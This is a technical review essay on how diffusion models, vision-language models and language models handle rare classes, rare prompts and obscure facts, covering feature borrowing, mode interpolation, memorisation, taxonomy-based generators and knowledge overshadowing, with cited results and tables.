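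The evidence for overlap has a similar gap, because Rodriguez and colleagues did not measure overlap in the bottleneck's full output. They used flat maps, which can make separate groups look mixed or exaggerate the distance between them. Two other mapping methods gave similar results, and the small number of trucks can't explain why the maps differ, because the same kinds of photographs were run through each network. Even if classes do overlap in the bottleneck, this may not harm the generated image, because a U-Net has connections that carry detail around the bottleneck. I would be more confident in the link if the amount of overlap predicted which classes borrowed most.

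### Tulips with borrowed features

Generated pictures of tulips show both harmful and useful borrowing. The thinned CIFAR-100 contains only six or seven tulip photographs. Class-balancing diffusion produced small flowers in large areas of grass, which Rodriguez and colleagues attribute to the common animal classes. Oriented calibration produced tulips that resembled other kinds of flower. CORAL's tulips kept their proper shape but took colours from related classes. Borrowing colours is useful here because tulips come in many colours and seven photographs can't show them all. It would be harmful for a flower that comes in only one colour, and a handful of photographs may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

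Both harmful examples come from methods that encourage classes to share features, and the comparison includes no tulips from the plain model. The source of the grass was also judged by eye. Real tulips often grow in grass, and Rodriguez and colleagues did not retrain the model without animals to see whether the grass disappeared.

### Methods that share features on purpose

Qin and colleagues had seen plain diffusion models draw rare classes with little variety and sometimes unrecognisably. Their remedy was to make the classes more alike. For each noisy training picture *x*, the network estimates the noise under the true label *y* and under another label *y*′ drawn at random. Training then penalises the difference,

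*t* × ‖ε(*x*, *y*) − ε(*x*, *y*′)‖²,

where ε is the network's noise estimate and *t* is the step number, which is largest for the noisiest pictures. A rare class can thereby pick up general features, such as a sensible composition, from common ones. If the penalty is too effective, the label stops mattering. Qin and colleagues found that the model could collapse into giving the same output for every label, and they changed how the penalty updates the network to prevent this.

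Oriented calibration shares features more directly. As Rodriguez and colleagues describe it, when the network learns to remove noise from a rare-class picture, the method sometimes uses a common-class picture as the target, depending on the class sizes and how similar the pictures are. *Long-Tailed Diffusion Models with Oriented Calibration* argues that earlier methods relied too much on the network's own predictions for each label, which can be biased during training.

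Overlap optimisation (DiffROP), a 2024 method from Yan and colleagues, pushes classes apart as CORAL does, but acts on the network's output rather than the bottleneck. Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025) object in *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* that DiffROP only separates pictures of different classes and doesn't add variety within a class.

Pulling classes together and pushing them apart can both help, plausibly because they matter at different steps of generation. Chen and colleagues show that pictures started from the same noise share much of their broad layout in the early steps, even if their labels differ. Their method therefore nearly removes the label's influence early on, when a rare class can safely use a common layout. A second penalty spreads pictures apart regardless of class. CORAL puts more weight on the late steps, when the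 details that distinguish a class appear.

Chen and colleagues report a separate FID for the rarest third of classes, which supply about 3% of the training images in two of their datasets. On one of these, a thinned version of TinyImageNet, their method lowered this score from 40.1 to 30.4. Class-balancing diffusion raised it to 48.1, although it had beaten the plain model on every dataset in the CORAL study. Much of the improvement from Chen and colleagues' method came from resampling, or showing the network rare pictures more often, which alone lowered the score to 33.6. The new penalties alone lowered it only to 37.9. The benefit of resampling fits the experiment with handwritten digits, in which extra weight on rare digits made the network learn them sooner. But Qin and colleagues found that resampling easily made results worse, and Chen and colleagues warn that it makes the network overfit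 the few rare photographs.

### Blends that were never in the data

A diffusion model can also produce outputs that lie between its training examples. Aithal, Maini and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), using a model that generates single numbers. The 50,000 training numbers formed three tight clusters, or *modes*, around 1, 2 and 3. Each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.05, so practically no training number was near 1.5. Yet some of the 100 million numbers they drew from the trained model fell between the clusters, an effect they called *mode interpolation*.

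The blends arise from the way the network estimates the *score*, which gives the direction in which the data become more probable at each point, and how steeply. Numbers just below 1.5 should move down towards 1, and those just above it up towards 2. With these clusters, the correct score goes from about −190 to +190 within a distance of 0.02. The network learned a smoother curve, so it didn't move numbers near 1.5 strongly enough and some stayed there. When Aithal and colleagues used the exact score instead of the network, no numbers landed in the gaps. The blends also became rarer with more training data and with more distance between clusters. In a square grid of 25 clusters, they appeared only between nearest neighbours, not along the diagonals.

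Image models also seemed to blend their training examples. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images that could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, but never two of the same shape. About 5% of the images it generated contained a repeated shape. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some hands with extra or missing fingers, but these are harder to identify as blends than a number that falls between two clusters in the training data.

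Mode interpolation helps explain why similar things mix, but not why features of the common one replace those of the rare one, since all three clusters were equally common. Its blends are also impossible by definition, whereas borrowing features from a common class often gives a plausible result, such as an oriole with a red shoulder.

Aithal and colleagues also built a detector. At any step, the noise estimate implies a prediction of the finished picture. This prediction settles for ordinary outputs but keeps changing for blends, so the detector uses its variance over a range of steps to flag likely blends. In the three-cluster example, the detector removed 95% of the impossible numbers and kept 98% of the rest. For shapes, both figures were 95%, but only about 5% of the shape pictures were impossible, so about half of those removed would have been fine. For hands, with about 130 labelled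 pictures, it removed 80% of the faulty ones and kept 81% of the good ones. The detector would probably miss a borrowed feature that the model settles on early, because the prediction would hardly change after that.

In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026), Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues tested whether smoothness causes the blends. When they made the learned score smoother by penalising large weights, more numbers fell between clusters. Training on less data had the same effect. They then penalised smoothness, most strongly in the final steps. In a plain diffusion model, the share of faulty hands fell from 23% to 5%, and the share of impossible shape pictures from 30% to 3%. Models that work on a compressed version of the picture improved less, with faulty hands falling from 20% to 17%.

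The experiment with numbers is good evidence for the cause. The evidence from pictures is weaker, because the penalty uses the network's estimate of its own uncertainty as a rough substitute for smoothness. The penalty may have helped for other reasons.

Bhosale and colleagues also checked whether their method just replaced blends with copies of training images. They trained models on pictures of chess positions, where software can test whether a position is legal and whether it appeared in the training data. The method reduced the share of generated positions that were illegal and increased the share of legal positions that were new.

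### Copies of isolated pictures

Less data produced more blends in the experiment with numbers, but it produced copies of training pictures in CORAL's small balanced collection. The difference may come from how closely the network fits its data. A network that fitted a finite training set perfectly would not blend, because the best possible noise estimates lead back to the training pictures.

In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt (2026) worked out where copying should occur. A random picture has some probability *p* of falling inside a ball of fixed size around a given point in the space of all possible pictures, so a training set of *P* pictures will have *P* × *p* of them there on average. When this number is large, the model can fill in the space between neighbouring pictures, but when it is far below one, any training picture nearby is isolated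 and the model tends to reproduce it. The change between these behaviours is abrupt in the limit of very many dimensions.

Their experiments showed a gradual version of this pattern. They trained models on parts of CIFAR-10 and counted an output as a copy if it was at least three times closer to one training picture than to any other. A single model produced both copies and new pictures, and the copies were mostly of isolated photographs. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first where pictures were close together. The models copied trucks and automobiles more than airplanes and ships, probably because pictures of airplanes and ships often share a blue background. No class was made rare on purpose, so this difference reflects variety rather than rarity. Portraits with hats, about 5% of a celebrity collection, were also copied more, but they are both rarer and more varied than portraits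 without hats.

The theory offers a way to connect these results with CORAL. When several classes are present, the class with the most pictures around a point determines whether the model blends or copies there. The model should therefore blend when a rare class closely resembles a common one, which supplies plenty of neighbours, and copy when the rare class resembles nothing else and has only its own few pictures. But if the network follows the label *truck* strictly, only the 50 trucks count as neighbours, which makes copying more likely. Merger and Goldt suggest this effect of labels but did not test it on rare classes.

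### Typical pictures first

A second 2026 study, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* by Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, found that diffusion models copy typical examples before unusual ones, which seems to be the opposite result. They trained models on 16-symbol strings generated by a grammar that starts with one symbol and expands every symbol into a pair, four times over. Some expansions were more common than others. The training set held 20,000 distinct strings out of more than 6 billion possible ones. The first strings that the models copied exactly were those made of common expansions. Repetition of whole strings can't explain this, but the common parts appeared in many strings, so the network got more training on them.

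The effect disappeared when the uneven frequencies were at the top level of the grammar, which corresponds to an object's class. A rare class is rare at that level, so the finding is about unusual features and gives no reason to expect that a model will copy common classes before rare ones.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also found that common features can displace rare ones late in training. Their models first learned to use each expansion about as often as it occurred in the data. When copying began, they used the most common expansion too often and rarer ones too rarely. A model trained on 10,000 celebrity portraits went through a similar phase, in which its faces drifted towards common attributes. These models were not given labels, so the drift is a loss of variety rather than a wrong feature given to a particular rare thing. Even so, it means that an error that training has corrected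 could return if training goes on too long. Stopping when performance on unseen data started to worsen generally avoided the problem, though the margin was sometimes small.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Merger and Goldt calculated what share of the outputs closest to each training picture were copies. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when the first copy appeared. Suppose a model produces 1,000 faces closest to a typical portrait, of which 1% are copies, and 5 faces closest to an unusual one, of which 40% are copies. That makes ten copies of the typical portrait and two of the unusual one, so a copy of the typical portrait will probably appear first, even though the unusual one has a much higher rate of copying.

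The two papers also define an unusual picture differently. Merger and Goldt measure the distance between pictures pixel by pixel, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues use listed attributes such as baldness or lipstick. A portrait with common attributes can therefore be unusual by the pixel measure if it has a strange background. This difference could plausibly reconcile their findings, but confirming that requires a test that applies both measures to the same model and pictures.

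### When to expect a copy and when a blend

A model is more likely to copy its training pictures of a rare class if the class looks unlike the common ones and its few pictures differ from each other. Copying is also more likely if the network is large, training is long, or the rare pictures are shown more often. The model is more likely to blend in features of a common class if the two classes look similar, the network is small, training stops early, or a penalty makes the classes more alike. By this reasoning, the epaulet oriole is a good candidate for blending, because the training set has so many pictures of similar black birds.

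Copying and blending can also occur in the same picture. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models reproduce parts of training examples before they reproduce whole ones, so a new combination may consist of copied parts. For example, a model could copy a truck correctly from one photograph but place it in front of a background inferred from pictures of automobiles.

These predictions come from small models that use fixed labels or none, whereas commercial generators respond to text prompts, which can describe a rare species in many ways. None of these studies varied similarity while holding rarity fixed. One could do so by training two models on the same 50 photographs of trucks, showing each photograph equally often, and adding 5,000 photographs of cars to one training set and 5,000 of flowers to the other. If similarity decides the outcome, the first model should give its trucks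 the features of cars, and the second should mostly reproduce the 50 truck photographs.

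## Rare species and unusual objects in image generation and image reading

A text prompt can be rare because it contains a species name that hardly occurs in the training data, or because it combines familiar words that seldom go together, such as *furry* and *frog*. When a model reads a picture, the unusual thing can also be in the picture itself. These cases differ in how much information the model lacks. A model asked to draw an obscure bird may never have learned what the bird's plumage looks like, whereas a picture of a five-legged dog gives the model all five legs as input.

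### A rare thing with a name

General image models almost never draw the right species when given its scientific name. *TaxaAdapter* reports a test on 1,103 species of animals, plants and fungi, one from each family, in which a classifier trained on real photographs identified the species in each generated picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew 1.9% of the species correctly, FLUX.1-dev 1.8% and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 1.2%. The classifier identifies 72% of real photographs correctly, so a perfect generator would probably score about the same.

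Part of the problem is that the prompts named each species in Latin, listing every rank from kingdom to species. On another set of 500 species, FLUX.1-dev's accuracy rose from 12.4% to 21.3% when the prompts used common names such as "Brewer's sparrow". On the first set, prompting with descriptions of each species' appearance raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's accuracy from 1.9% to 13.2%. The model could draw some of the right features when the prompt described them, so it had learned those features but had not connected them with the species' name.

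Three recent systems try to fill such gaps using taxonomy, the tree that groups species into genera, families, orders and so on. Species close together on the tree tend to look alike, so it shows which species' features can be used to fill gaps about another.

*TaxaDiffusion* (2025) describes a model trained on the taxonomic tree from the top down. In the early stages, the labels contain only the broad ranks, so lions and hyenas are both labeled as carnivores and the network learns what carnivores have in common. Each later stage adds a rank and freezes what the earlier stages learned. By the last stage, the network only has to learn how a rare species differs from the rest of its genus. Saxe and colleagues found that deep networks tend to learn in a similar order anyway. But the strict order may not matter much. Training on randomly chosen ranks gave a better FID (29.5 against 31.9) and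 slightly worse scores on the other two measures.

Changing the guidance seems to have helped more. The new version compares the noise estimate for the species with the estimate for its whole kingdom, rather than with the one for no label, which pushes the picture away from a generic animal. FID fell from 47.6 to 32.4, and the pictures matched their species names better.

TaxaAdapter keeps Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged and adds a second input from BioCLIP, a model trained to match photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names. BioCLIP represents similar relatives with similar lists of numbers, so a species with few photographs can benefit from those of its relatives. On the 1,103 species, accuracy rose to 61.4%. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from taxonomic relationships. In a separate experiment, replacing each species' higher taxonomic ranks with those of an unrelated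 species lowered accuracy only from 73.6% to 71.1%. But BioCLIP may infer the true ancestry from the species name, in which case this test understates the contribution of relatives.

Sun, Duan and Chen (2026), in *TreeAdapter*, attach a separate small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to every species and every group on the tree. To draw a particular species of pelican, the model adds up the adapters for the species, its genus and the larger groups above it. Training runs in the opposite order from TaxaDiffusion's, starting with the species adapters. The group adapters then learn whatever the species adapters did not capture.

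The design makes it possible to test what shared features do on their own. Sun and colleagues did this with 275 bird species, measuring realism with FID and using BioCLIP to score how well each picture matched its species:

| Adapters used | FID (lower is better) | Match to species (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Species only | 32.9 | 73.4 |
| Groups only | 27.5 | 70.5 |
| Both | 27.2 | 73.6 |

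With group adapters alone, the pictures were realistic as a collection, but closely related birds became nearly interchangeable. Larger group adapters improved FID but worsened the match to species. Shared features were also useful. For example, pelican species have the same kind of bill and pouch, and the full model drew these more consistently than the model with only species adapters.

TaxaAdapter's test on rare species used image-quality scores rather than species accuracy, because nobody can train a reliable classifier on one or two photographs. For species with a single training image, its FID was 32.2, against 43.4 for plain Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the group adapters also improved FID while making the birds less distinct, so TaxaAdapter's better FID on rare species could come from drawing a convincing generic relative. Sun and colleagues do score species identity on a fish collection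 in which about 88% of species have five or fewer training images. The match to species rose from 58.2 for the base model to 72.6 with TaxaAdapter, against 66.7 for TaxaDiffusion. They report only averages over all species, so it is unclear whether the rarest ones gained as much as the rest.

On 51 bird species absent from its training data, TaxaAdapter reached 38.8% accuracy, compared with 9.6% for the best general model. Its accuracy was 59.4% on the 16 species that were in BioCLIP's training data and 29.4% on the 35 that were not, compared with 7.1% on those 35 for plain Stable Diffusion 1.5. On 100 fish species absent from both TaxaAdapter's and BioCLIP's training data, it reached only 8.3%, compared with 1.9% for the best general model. Stable Diffusion's web data may still have included some of these species. Each of the 35 birds also had a relative in TaxaAdapter's training data, in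 the same genus for 14 of them and in the same family for the other 21. A picture counts as correct if the classifier scores it as more like the right species than any other, so features inferred from relatives can sometimes be enough.

The inference is clearer with an invented species. TaxaAdapter's developers combined the names of two real birds, *Oenanthe familiaris* and *Ploceus ocularis*, into the non-existent *Oenanthe ocularis*. The model drew a bird with the black eye line of *Ploceus ocularis*. Since no such bird exists, the eye line must be inferred, as must the answers about made-up people in Saynova and colleagues' experiment.

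Sharing features works less well for species with few relatives. TaxaDiffusion's training data included only 19 photographs of lungfish, from five species, and the lungfish it generated often lacked the right details. Their FID was 159.8, compared with 27.8 for ray-finned fish, the class that makes up most of the collection. That gap exaggerates the failure, because FID tends to be higher with fewer images, and the comparison used 250 images of lungfish and 6,000 of ray-finned fish. The lungfish images also matched their species names less well (8.9 against 13.8), but they scored better on a third measure, visual similarity to real photographs.

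None of these studies shows that the general models' errors resemble a common relative of the rare species. Sun and colleagues write that such models fall back on the broad category they have seen often, which is plausible but untested in their study. When a classifier rejects a generated picture of a rare sparrow, it must assign the picture to another species. If the models were filling gaps with a common relative's features, that species should usually be a relative with more photographs in the training data. The published scores don't show whether this happens, because an accuracy of 2% is equally consistent with birds that resemble no particular species.

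### An unusual combination

An image generator's training data probably includes many images of dolphins and many of thorns, but hardly any of the two together. When asked for "a thorny dolphin", the generator often draws an ordinary dolphin. Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RADIANCE*, call this "prior dominance", meaning that the object's usual look suppresses the unusual attribute while the model removes noise.

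The way diffusion models work makes this likely. In the first steps the picture is nearly all noise, so the network's estimate depends mostly on what training pictures with similar captions looked like, and nearly all photographed dolphins are smooth. Once a smooth body begins to form, the network is more likely to predict smooth skin at the next step. Guidance exaggerates the difference the caption makes to the noise estimate, so it can't help much if the word *thorny* barely changes that estimate for a dolphin.

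*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* gives some examples of this process inside a model, using attention maps, which show how strongly each part of a picture draws on a particular word. With an ordinary prompt, "a brownish octopus", attention to the adjective stayed on the animal throughout. With a rare prompt, attention to the adjective spread out and weakened sharply in the middle and late steps. A few maps cannot show whether the fading attention caused the failure or resulted from it.

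The most direct evidence that models replace rare things with common, similar ones comes from video. In *DCR*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) had a language model replace the rare element in each prompt with its most frequent counterpart, so that "a snowy beach" became "a tropical beach". They report that videos made from the rewritten prompt alone closely matched the failed videos made from the original. This suggests that the failed videos showed the common scene rather than a poor likeness of the rare one. However, some resemblance is inevitable because both prompts ask for a beach, so the failed videos would need to look more like the tropical beach than like other beaches the model could have drawn.

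In one example, the prompt was "a glowing clay pot" and the ordinary version was a clay pot in natural light. The video model Mochi instead produced a glowing sphere, keeping the unusual attribute but changing the object to one that more often glows. A rare combination can therefore shift towards either the object's usual look or an object that more often has the attribute.

The words themselves can be rare too. For a test in *Imbalance in Balance* (2025), researchers sampled concepts from different frequency ranges, paired them up and wrote captions for the pairs. Models were better at combining concepts that were more common in the training data. So some failures that seem to come from a strong association between an object and its usual features may instead come from too few training examples of one of the words.

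#### Starting from something common

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a method around this weakness in *Rare-to-Frequent*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They first asked Stable Diffusion 3.0 for flower-patterned animals, and its images got worse as the animals became rarer in LAION, a large public collection of web images. They then used the prompt "flower-patterned bear" for a few early generation steps and switched back to the original animal. The model easily draws a flower-patterned bear, as a kind of soft toy, and starting from one made its images of the rare animals much better.

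In the full method, a language model chooses the helper prompt by keeping the unusual attribute and replacing the object with one that suits it better, so "a hairy frog" might become "a hairy animal". The generator alternates between the two prompts and then continues with the original alone. The language model also rates how much visual detail the attribute needs, from 1 to 5. The generator stops using the helper after the first 10% of the steps at level 1, which suits broad shapes, and after the first 80% at level 5, because fine texture forms late.

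Park and colleagues explain why this can work with a model in which each image is just two numbers, one for the attribute and one for the object. True furry frogs cluster around (0, 0) with a spread of 1 in each direction. The network has the right centre for them, but its spread along the attribute axis is 20, because it has seen so few. Furry dogs cluster around (0, 10), and the network has learned them accurately, with a spread of 1. Suppose the generator now follows a weighted average of the two scores, with 80% of the weight on the frog. Variances combine through their inverses, so the new variance along the attribute axis is

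1 / (0.8/400 + 0.2/1) ≈ 4.95,

which is a spread of about 2.2. The centre moves to (0, 2). Measured by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one cluster must move to become the other, the error falls from 19 to about 2.3. The dogs have supplied a much better idea of *furry*, but they have also moved the animal two units towards a dog.

This explains how a common concept can help, but not why generators default to the ordinary version. The calculation assumes that the network's distribution of furry frogs is centred correctly but too spread out, so its frogs would be too furry as often as not furry enough. If a generator consistently draws smooth frogs, the centre of its distribution must have shifted.

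#### What the successors found

Several papers from 2026 criticise Rare-to-Frequent because the helper can add unwanted features to the image. For "a bearded apple" the helper is a bearded person, and *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* reports that unrelated human features can then distort the apple. Ni and colleagues show a thorny dolphin that has thorns but is no longer recognisable as a dolphin. In these examples the source of the borrowed features is known, since the method chose the common neighbour.

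Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, also object to the schedule, because the language model can give the same prompt a different level of detail on different runs, which changes the picture, and because a fixed switching point ignores how the picture is developing. Their method switches when attention to the relevant words has settled. It also takes the numerical summary of the rare prompt and removes the part that points in the same direction as the common prompt's summary, leaving a direction that represents what is unusual. The average score on RareBench, a set of rare prompts published with Rare-to-Frequent, rose from 75.7 to 83.1.

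Ni and colleagues use feedback instead. At every step, their system estimates the finished picture and compares it with one reference image for the object and one for the attribute. If the estimate starts to look less like the attribute reference early on, the system strengthens the attribute and suppresses the object. Later, it does the reverse if the resemblance to the object is falling.

The scores on RareBench come from GPT-4o or another language model grading the pictures, and they differ considerably between papers. The second column below averages the eight standard categories:

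| Generator | Reported by Ni and colleagues | Reported in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 61.5 | 73.6 |
| 3.0 with Rare-to-Frequent | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 | 79.1 |
| 3.5 with Rare-to-Frequent | 81.7 | – |
| 3.5 with RADIANCE | 84.7 | – |
| 3.5 with counterfactual inference | – | 88.4 |

Rare-to-Frequent improves Stable Diffusion 3.0 by 14 points in one column and by less than 2 in the other, so its measured benefit depends heavily on the grader. In both columns, upgrading to the next version of the generator helped at least as much as adding the method. On the newer version, the method's gain in the first column shrinks to about 6 points. General progress in image models has therefore removed part of the problem these methods address, at least for prompts like those in RareBench.

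#### Pushing the ordinary version away

Some of the newer methods move away from a common neighbour instead of starting from one. The counterfactual method adds a term to ordinary guidance:

*s* × [ε(*x*, "a hairy octopus") − ε(*x*, "an octopus")],

where ε is again the noise estimate for the noisy picture *x*, and *s* sets the strength. Subtracting the ordinary octopus should leave the effect of *hairy*. A large *s* breaks the animal's shape, so the method also supplies an outline taken from a picture of a normal octopus.

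One control experiment varied the prompt that the method subtracts. Subtracting the prompt for the matching ordinary object worked best, which fits the idea that the ordinary version competes with the rare one. But subtracting an unrelated prompt, such as "a car", or an empty prompt also improved on the plain generator, so some of the gain comes from stronger guidance or the outline rather than from removing the ordinary object.

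Kang and Zwicker's correction is more selective. It compares the guidance from the rare prompt with weaker guidance from the ordinary one, and removes the part of the rare prompt's guidance that points towards the ordinary version. By their formula, the correction applies only when the weaker guidance pushes the picture further in the rare prompt's direction than the rare prompt's own guidance does. The correction gets stronger towards the end of its active period, because applying it from the start disrupted the scene's layout. They report better results than standard guidance in all eight categories they tested.

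These methods work without retraining the generator, which suggests that the generators had already learned much of what they needed. *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* supports this by showing that choosing the starting noise carefully, with the help of a few reference images, can be enough to produce a rare concept. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* describes an intervention that needs neither extra training nor a language model. But the general models drew no more than about 13% of rare species correctly, even with a written description of each, so much of what they lacked was information about the species.

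### An unusual thing in plain view

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models report what is in a picture or what is usually there. They altered pictures of familiar things, giving mammals such as dogs a fifth leg, birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and changing chess positions, game boards and other patterns. They then asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count things such as the legs and stripes.

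The models counted perfectly on the unaltered pictures, but averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones and only about 2% on those of animals. Around three-quarters of the wrong answers gave the number typical of the category, such as four legs for the five-legged dog. The fifth leg was visible in the picture, so a gap in the training data about this particular dog cannot explain the error.

The models might instead count badly. Their perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't rule this out, because a model can answer "four" for a normal dog without looking at its legs. Adding a leg is also an imperfect test, since legs overlap and a model that misses one of five will also answer "four". Removing a leg is a better test, because a model relying on the usual number of legs would still answer "four", while a model that overlooks legs would answer "three" or fewer.

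Other results are harder to explain by poor counting alone. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name into the altered picture, such as "Adidas" beside the four-striped logo, accuracy fell further. The stripes were as easy to count as before, so the name probably strengthened the expectation of three stripes, although any added text might distract a model somewhat. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, raised accuracy by only 2 points on average, while removing the background raised it by about 21 points. The background may have been prompting the usual answer, but legs are also easier to see without it.

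Poor perception and strong expectations can also work together. Suppose one dog photograph in 1,000 shows five legs, and a model's vision detects the fifth leg 90% of the time but also reports one on 1% of normal dogs. When it detects five legs, the chance that they are really there is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

"Four" is then the better answer, even though the model's vision is usually right. As in shrinkage, the category outweighs an unreliable observation. If false detections fell to one in 100,000, the chance that a detection is correct would rise to about 99%, and answering "four" would be a mistake. A low score on altered pictures therefore does not by itself show that a model weighs evidence badly, because relying on the category may be sensible for ordinary photographs.

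The fairest control would be to have a model count equally visible parts on something with no usual number of them, such as five similar legs on an invented piece of furniture. Errors on the furniture would measure how well the model detects and counts parts, and the difference between its scores on the furniture and on five-legged dogs would measure the effect of expectation.

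## When a language model gives a rare subject the facts of a common one

A language model asked for an obscure poet's birthplace relies on what it learned in training. Early research measured how often such answers were right. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

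People who could read the relevant article did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document they had found for a sample of questions. The second version did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so those documents were a cause of the first version's correct answers.

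None of this shows that models borrow, because the test records only whether each answer is right. Suppose a model names the right birthplace for 25 of 100 obscure poets. The other 75 answers could all be the birthplaces of more famous poets from the same country, or cities with no connection to the poet, and the score would be the same. Some of the 25 correct answers could be borrowed too, since Florence is a sensible guess for any medieval Tuscan poet. The model trained on the reduced text would be a good place to look for borrowing, because its answers about the deleted facts had to come from text about something else, apart from any documents that the search missed. But Kandpal and colleagues analysed only how often it was right.

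More recent models also differ in what they do when they know little. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list everything they knew about a subject and checked the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. *Precision* is the share of a model's statements that those pages support, and *recall* is the share of the facts on those pages that the model produced. They sorted 600 subjects into three groups by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them:

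| Model | Measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4 produced a smaller share of the facts about obscure subjects than about popular ones, but its statements were nearly as accurate, so it mostly left the gaps empty. DeepSeek's statements became less accurate for obscure subjects, which suggests that it filled more of the gaps with false ones. Llama's results varied little with popularity. The instructions encouraged leaving gaps, since they said an obscure subject might have only five or ten facts and asked for an empty list if the subject was unfamiliar. None of these subjects is extremely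 rare, because each has a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

Giordano and Razniewski also asked about 100 subjects that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait and an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 listed facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek about 43 and Llama about 91. The counts don't separate invention from borrowing, which would include giving Dresden's railway the features of Berlin's. One error about a real building looks more like borrowing. GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference pages contradicted both. Goff taught in Norman and designed well-known houses there, so the model may have given an obscure house the details of famous ones.

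### Knowledge overshadowing

Researchers can show that one fact has displaced another by choosing both facts in advance and controlling how often each appears in training, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They call it *knowledge overshadowing* when a frequent fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording. In their opening example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, as if the question had not included the word *singer*.

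The *shared words* are those that appear in both a common prompt and a rare one, and the *distinguishing words* are those that differ. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", *singer* is the distinguishing word and all the others are shared. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the common answer to the common prompt, where it is correct. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often the model gives that same answer to the rare prompt, where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

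R = HR / RR.

If a model gives the common answer to 90 of 100 common prompts and to 45 of 100 rare ones, R is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. An R of 0 means the model never gives the common answer to a rare prompt. An R of 1 means the words that distinguish the rare prompts don't change how often the model gives the common answer.

R can be misleading without the two rates used to calculate it. A poorly trained model might give the common answer to only 20 of the common prompts and 16 of the rare ones. Its R would be 0.8, even though it made this error on about a third as many rare prompts as the other model. R also doesn't show whether the model answered the remaining rare prompts correctly or got them wrong in some other way.

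Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen words and word fragments, so nothing the models had learned elsewhere could affect the results. The common pattern appeared 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as often as the rare one. In other runs they varied the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinguishing words, also up to 100:1, or the size of the model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For the frequency ratio *P*, the law is

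R = α log(*P*/*P*c),

where α and *P*c are constants fitted to the data. The laws for length and size have the same form. Each doubling of *P* therefore adds the same amount to R. If R were 0.5 at a ratio of 10:1 and 0.7 at 100:1, it would be about 0.56 at 20:1 and 0.9 at 1,000:1.

The law describes only a limited range. The line has to flatten eventually, because a model is unlikely to give the common answer more often where that answer is wrong than where it is right. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports similar experiments in which the relative rate for Llama-2-7B was already 78.5% at 10:1 and reached 100% at 100:1.

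Overshadowing differs from filling a gap because the rare fact was always in the training data, as it was in the eye-ring example. But the random sequences had no meaning, so the common and rare patterns were alike only in their wording. These runs show that shared wording is enough for one answer to displace another, but not how much more displacement to expect when two things are also alike in reality, as the oriole and the blackbird are.

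To test the law on ordinary English, Zhang and colleagues further trained existing models on invented facts, such as where a fictional event took place. They used the curves from the random sequences to predict R, and the predictions were off by an average of 8% of the true value, which would be 4 percentage points if the true rate was 50%. In the 2024 experiments on the locations of invented events, the relative rate for Llama-2-7B was 51.2% at a ratio of 10:1 and 74.4% at 100:1. The English results make it less likely that the effect occurs only in meaningless text.

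Evidence from ordinary training is thinner. The 2024 experiments included OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Its training text had 431 mentions for the male side of that comparison and none for the female side. The 2025 paper has an example closer to feature borrowing. When asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, a paper by Yi Tay and others, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws. These examples were selected, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

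### Recovering the neglected words

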